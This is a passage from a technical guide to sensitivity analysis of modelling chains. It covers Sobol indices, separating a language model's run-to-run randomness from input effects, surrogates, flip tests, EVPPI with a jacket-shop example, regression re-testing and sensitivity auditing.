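The Morris method cannot show whether an input accounts for 5% of the variance or 50%, so the next step estimates first-order and total indices for the inputs that remain. The analyst draws two independent random tables, A and B. Each has N rows, and each row contains one value for every input. For input i, the analyst then makes a third table, C, which is a copy of A with the column for input i taken from B. Running the chain on every row gives

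S ≈ (1/N) Σ f(Bⱼ)·[f(Cⱼ) − f(Aⱼ)] / Var(Y)

T ≈ (1/2N) Σ [f(Aⱼ) − f(Cⱼ)]² / Var(Y)

Row j of A and row j of C differ only in input i, so any difference between their outputs comes from that input, either alone or through interactions with the other inputs. Half the average squared difference between two random draws equals their variance, which is why the sum gives the total index. Row j of B and row j of C share only input i, so their outputs are correlated only to the extent that input i has an effect by itself.

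Tables A and B take N runs each, and each of the k inputs needs its own table C of N runs, so the total is N(k + 2) runs. With ten inputs and N = 1,000, that is 12,000 runs. At three minutes per run, as with the two aviation models, this would take 25 days on one computer. All 60 inputs would take 62,000 runs, which is why the screening comes first.

#### Subtracting a language model's random variation

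A language model's random variation inflates the estimate of T, as it does in replay. To measure this variation, the operator can run table A again unchanged and calculate half the average squared difference between the two sets of outputs.

Suppose the shop adds a language model that reads customer reviews and adjusts the order, and the order has a variance of 10,000, or a standard deviation of 100 jackets.

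| What changes between the paired runs | Half the average squared difference | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's wording | 3,600 | 36% |
| Nothing | 2,500 | 25% |
| Difference, due to the wording | 1,100 | 11% |

Without the repeated runs, the operator would attribute 36% of the variance to the wording, when most of that is the model's own randomness. One repeat adds only N runs and serves for every input. Averaging five runs of each row would also shrink the random part, but it would take 60,000 runs. The operator should turn off any cache of earlier answers, because it would return identical text for identical requests and make the random variation seem to be zero. The random part doesn't need to be subtracted from the first-order estimate, since the random variation in B and C is independent and averages out.

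#### Surrogate models

When even 12,000 runs take too long, the operator can run the chain a few hundred times, fit a surrogate model (such as the emulators in the aviation case) to the results, and calculate the indices from that model. But the indices then describe the surrogate rather than the chain.

The operator should therefore hold back some of the real runs and measure how much of their variance the surrogate predicts. If it predicts 90%, the remaining 10% could come from any input, so an input that the surrogate ignores could have a true total index of up to 0.10. An error of that size may be acceptable in a ranking, but not if the input could change a recommendation.

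Surrogates are usually smooth, so they are least accurate where the chain jumps. AEDT's takeoff weight, for example, jumps at a flight distance of 1,500 nautical miles. A surrogate with few training runs would turn that jump into a slope, with the largest errors near the threshold. If the shop books an extra production run when Y exceeds 1.5, and the surrogate is typically off by 0.1, the operator should use the real chain whenever the surrogate predicts a Y between 1.4 and 1.6. A surrogate that predicts only a language model's average output leaves out the model's random variation. A surrogate also can't show the effect of changing anything that was held fixed in its training runs.

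#### Inputs that move together

The estimates above assume independent inputs. If two inputs are correlated, table C will combine values that rarely or never occur together, and the chain may return meaningless results for them. The indices also become harder to interpret. Suppose Y is the sum of two inputs, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Directly from the definitions,

S = (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9 and T = (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1

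for each input. Learning either one would remove 90% of the variance, because it reveals most of the other, but once the analyst knows one of them, the other adds little. The two first-order indices add up to 1.8, so they are no longer shares of a whole.

The simplest solution is to put correlated inputs in one group and draw their values together. The group then has a single index with its usual meaning and counts as one input in the formula for the number of runs, but the analyst cannot separate the effects of its members. If the members have a common cause further upstream, the operator should vary that cause instead. Another option is the δ measure that Anderson and colleagues applied to DICE, which also works with correlated inputs.

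### When methods disagree

Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, applied seven sensitivity analysis methods to two river simulators and one crop simulator. The methods included Morris, first-order and total indices, and several that fit regressions to the runs. The rankings were generally similar, though different methods can rank the same inputs differently. Choosing the input ranges was particularly critical for every method.

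That is some reassurance for an operator who can run only one method, but the test was fairly easy. The final analyses covered 6 to 13 inputs, after experts saw early results and reconsidered which to include, although the crop simulator has around 200. The simulators also ran quickly, and they always gave the same output for the same inputs, which a chain with a language model does not.

Newman and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement. W can be high even when methods disagree about which input matters most. For example, if one method ranks four inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, W is 0.9.

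An input with a high μ* but a low first-order index probably acts through interactions, so its total index should be high. If its total index is also low, the disagreement between the methods likely comes from too few runs, different ranges or a language model's random variation. The operator can check the first two by doubling N and confirming that both methods used the same ranges. If two inputs could still rank first, both should go on to the next step.

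Newman and colleagues also recommend checking that the outputs are sensible before calculating any index. A simulated order of minus 300 jackets suggests that a range is too wide or that some combination of inputs is impossible, and it would distort every index.

### Step 4: run flip tests and estimate the value of information

An input can explain most of the variance without affecting the decision, so the operator next has to check which of the ten remaining inputs can change the recommendation. This takes 21 runs, one at the default values and one at each end of every input's plausible range. If the recommendation changes at one end, the operator can find the tipping point by repeatedly testing the middle of the interval between the default and that end. Seven more runs shrink the interval to less than 1% of its original width. Near the tipping point, a language model may give different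 recommendations for identical inputs, in which case each test needs several runs.

Flip tests take far fewer runs than computing indices, so an operator with a simple yes-or-no decision could do them straight after the screening. But they change only one input at a time, so the operator should also test pairs of the inputs that Step 3 shows have large interactions.

A flip test shows that an input could change the decision but not how much it would be worth to know its true value before deciding. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) measures this:

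EVPPI(X) = E[ max over d of E(U | d, X) ] − max over d of E(U | d)

Here d is an option and U is its payoff. The last term is the average payoff of the option that looks best today. The term before it is the average payoff from learning X first and then picking the best option for that value.

Suppose the shop is deciding whether to book an extra production run. There is a 30% chance that demand is strong, in which case booking earns $100,000. Otherwise booking loses $40,000. Not booking earns nothing. Shipping is equally likely to cost $10,000 more or $10,000 less than expected.

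Without further information, booking earns an average of 0.3 × 100,000 − 0.7 × 40,000 = $2,000, so the shop should book. If it learned demand first, it would book only when demand was strong and would earn an average of 0.3 × 100,000 = $30,000. The EVPPI of demand is the difference, $28,000.

If the shop learned only the shipping cost, it would book when shipping is cheap, earning an average of $12,000, and not when shipping is expensive, because booking would then lose an average of $8,000. It would earn an average of $6,000 overall, so the EVPPI of shipping is $4,000. Learning both demand and the shipping cost is worth $28,000, not the $32,000 sum of their separate EVPPIs, because the shipping cost can no longer change the shop's decision once it knows demand.

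The EVPPI is the most that any study of the input could be worth. A real market test would sometimes be wrong, so it would be worth less. If it gave the right answer 80% of the time, whatever the true demand, it would be worth $16,400, and the shop should still pay $5,000 for it.

In this example, demand accounts for about 98% of the variance in the profit from booking. If a cheaper supplier raised that profit by $50,000 in every case, demand would still account for 98%, but booking would be the better choice even when demand was weak. The EVPPI of demand would drop to zero, so a market test would waste money.

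The operator can usually estimate the EVPPI from the runs in tables A and B. The operator calculates the payoff of each option in every run, sorts the runs by the value of X, cuts them into slices, and finds the option with the best average payoff in each slice. The estimate is the average of these best payoffs minus the average payoff, over all runs, of the best single option. It tends to be too high if each slice contains only a few runs, because an option can then look best by luck.

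The calculation requires a payoff for every outcome, and payoffs are harder to agree on for a car's emergency braking than for a jacket order. It also makes sense only for inputs that have a true value to learn. If the input is an ethical choice, as Stern considers δ to be, the operator should run the flip test and report which values lead to which recommendation.

### Step 5: re-test after any upstream change

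The results of steps 2 to 4 describe the chain as it was on the day of the test. A new model version, a corrected dataset or a reworded prompt can change which assumption is dominant. The operator doesn't have to repeat the whole procedure after every change if a small set of fixed test cases can show whether the chain's behavior has changed.

Twenty cases might be enough for a small chain. Some should be ordinary, some should lie close to a tipping point from step 4, and each built-in rule on the list should have at least one case that triggers it. For each case, the operator saves the output at every handoff as well as the final result. If a new version of the forecasting tool changes the demand estimate but the pricing tool sets the same discount, the final order may barely change, and the operator will see the difference only in the saved handoff.

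The PRA expects banks to do something similar for material changes by comparing a model's output before and after the change with actual outcomes. This expectation includes changes that build up over time in models that adjust themselves to new data.

If the chain includes a language model, the operator has to run each case several times. If the 20 cases run ten times each and 80% of the runs succeed, a drop of less than about 8 percentage points in the average success rate after an update could be chance. Results for single cases can be more informative. If a case succeeded ten times out of ten before the update and four times out of ten after it, chance alone would produce such a gap only about once in a hundred comparisons. An operator who checks 20 cases after every update should still expect occasional false alarms.

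The operator can test after an upstream change only if they know about it, and a notice on a web page, like the one NGFS posted, is easy to miss. The list from step 1 should therefore record how each owner announces changes. If an owner doesn't announce them, as with a hosted model that its provider may update silently, the operator can run the test cases on a schedule.

Fixed cases cannot reveal problems in situations they don't cover. Live inputs also drift away from the cases as customers and products change, so the operator should count how many live inputs fall outside the range of the original tests. If that number grows, or if someone adds a new assumption to the chain, the operator should repeat the screening in step 2.

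### Who chose the ranges

Every number in steps 2 to 4 depends on the ranges assigned to the inputs. In the worked example at the start, the logarithm of factor a had a standard deviation of 0.6, and a had a first-order index of 0.78. If the forecasting team had reported a standard deviation of 0.2, the same formula would give an index of 0.32, and a would look no more important than the other two factors. A team could therefore shield its forecast from scrutiny by understating its uncertainty.

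Sensitivity auditing extends the analysis to the people and motives behind the model. Saltelli and colleagues set out seven rules for it, which include checking whether someone is using the model as rhetoric, looking for hidden assumptions and understated uncertainty in the inputs, and asking whether the model addresses the right question. They also want the audit to involve people outside the modelling team, including those the decision affects, because insiders tend to share the same blind spots.

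The easiest way for an operator to do this is to add two columns to the list from step 1, recording who chose each range and what evidence supports it. The operator can then ask someone who would prefer a different recommendation to propose ranges for the dominant inputs, and repeat the flip test with those ranges. If the recommendation holds under both sets of ranges, the choice between them matters little. Otherwise, the people making the decision should know that the recommendation depends on whose ranges they used.

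An outsider who dislikes a recommendation can propose a range so wide that no recommendation would hold across it. Both sides should therefore have to give evidence for their ranges.

Evidence can also be misleading if it all comes from the same period. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks priced bundles of up to two thousand mortgages with a formula that used a correlation to represent how likely two borrowers were to default together. Saltelli and colleagues recount that analysts had estimated this correlation from a short record of rising house prices, when joint defaults were rare. A sensitivity analysis that took its range from the same record would have made the bundles look safe, because the record contained no fall in house prices.
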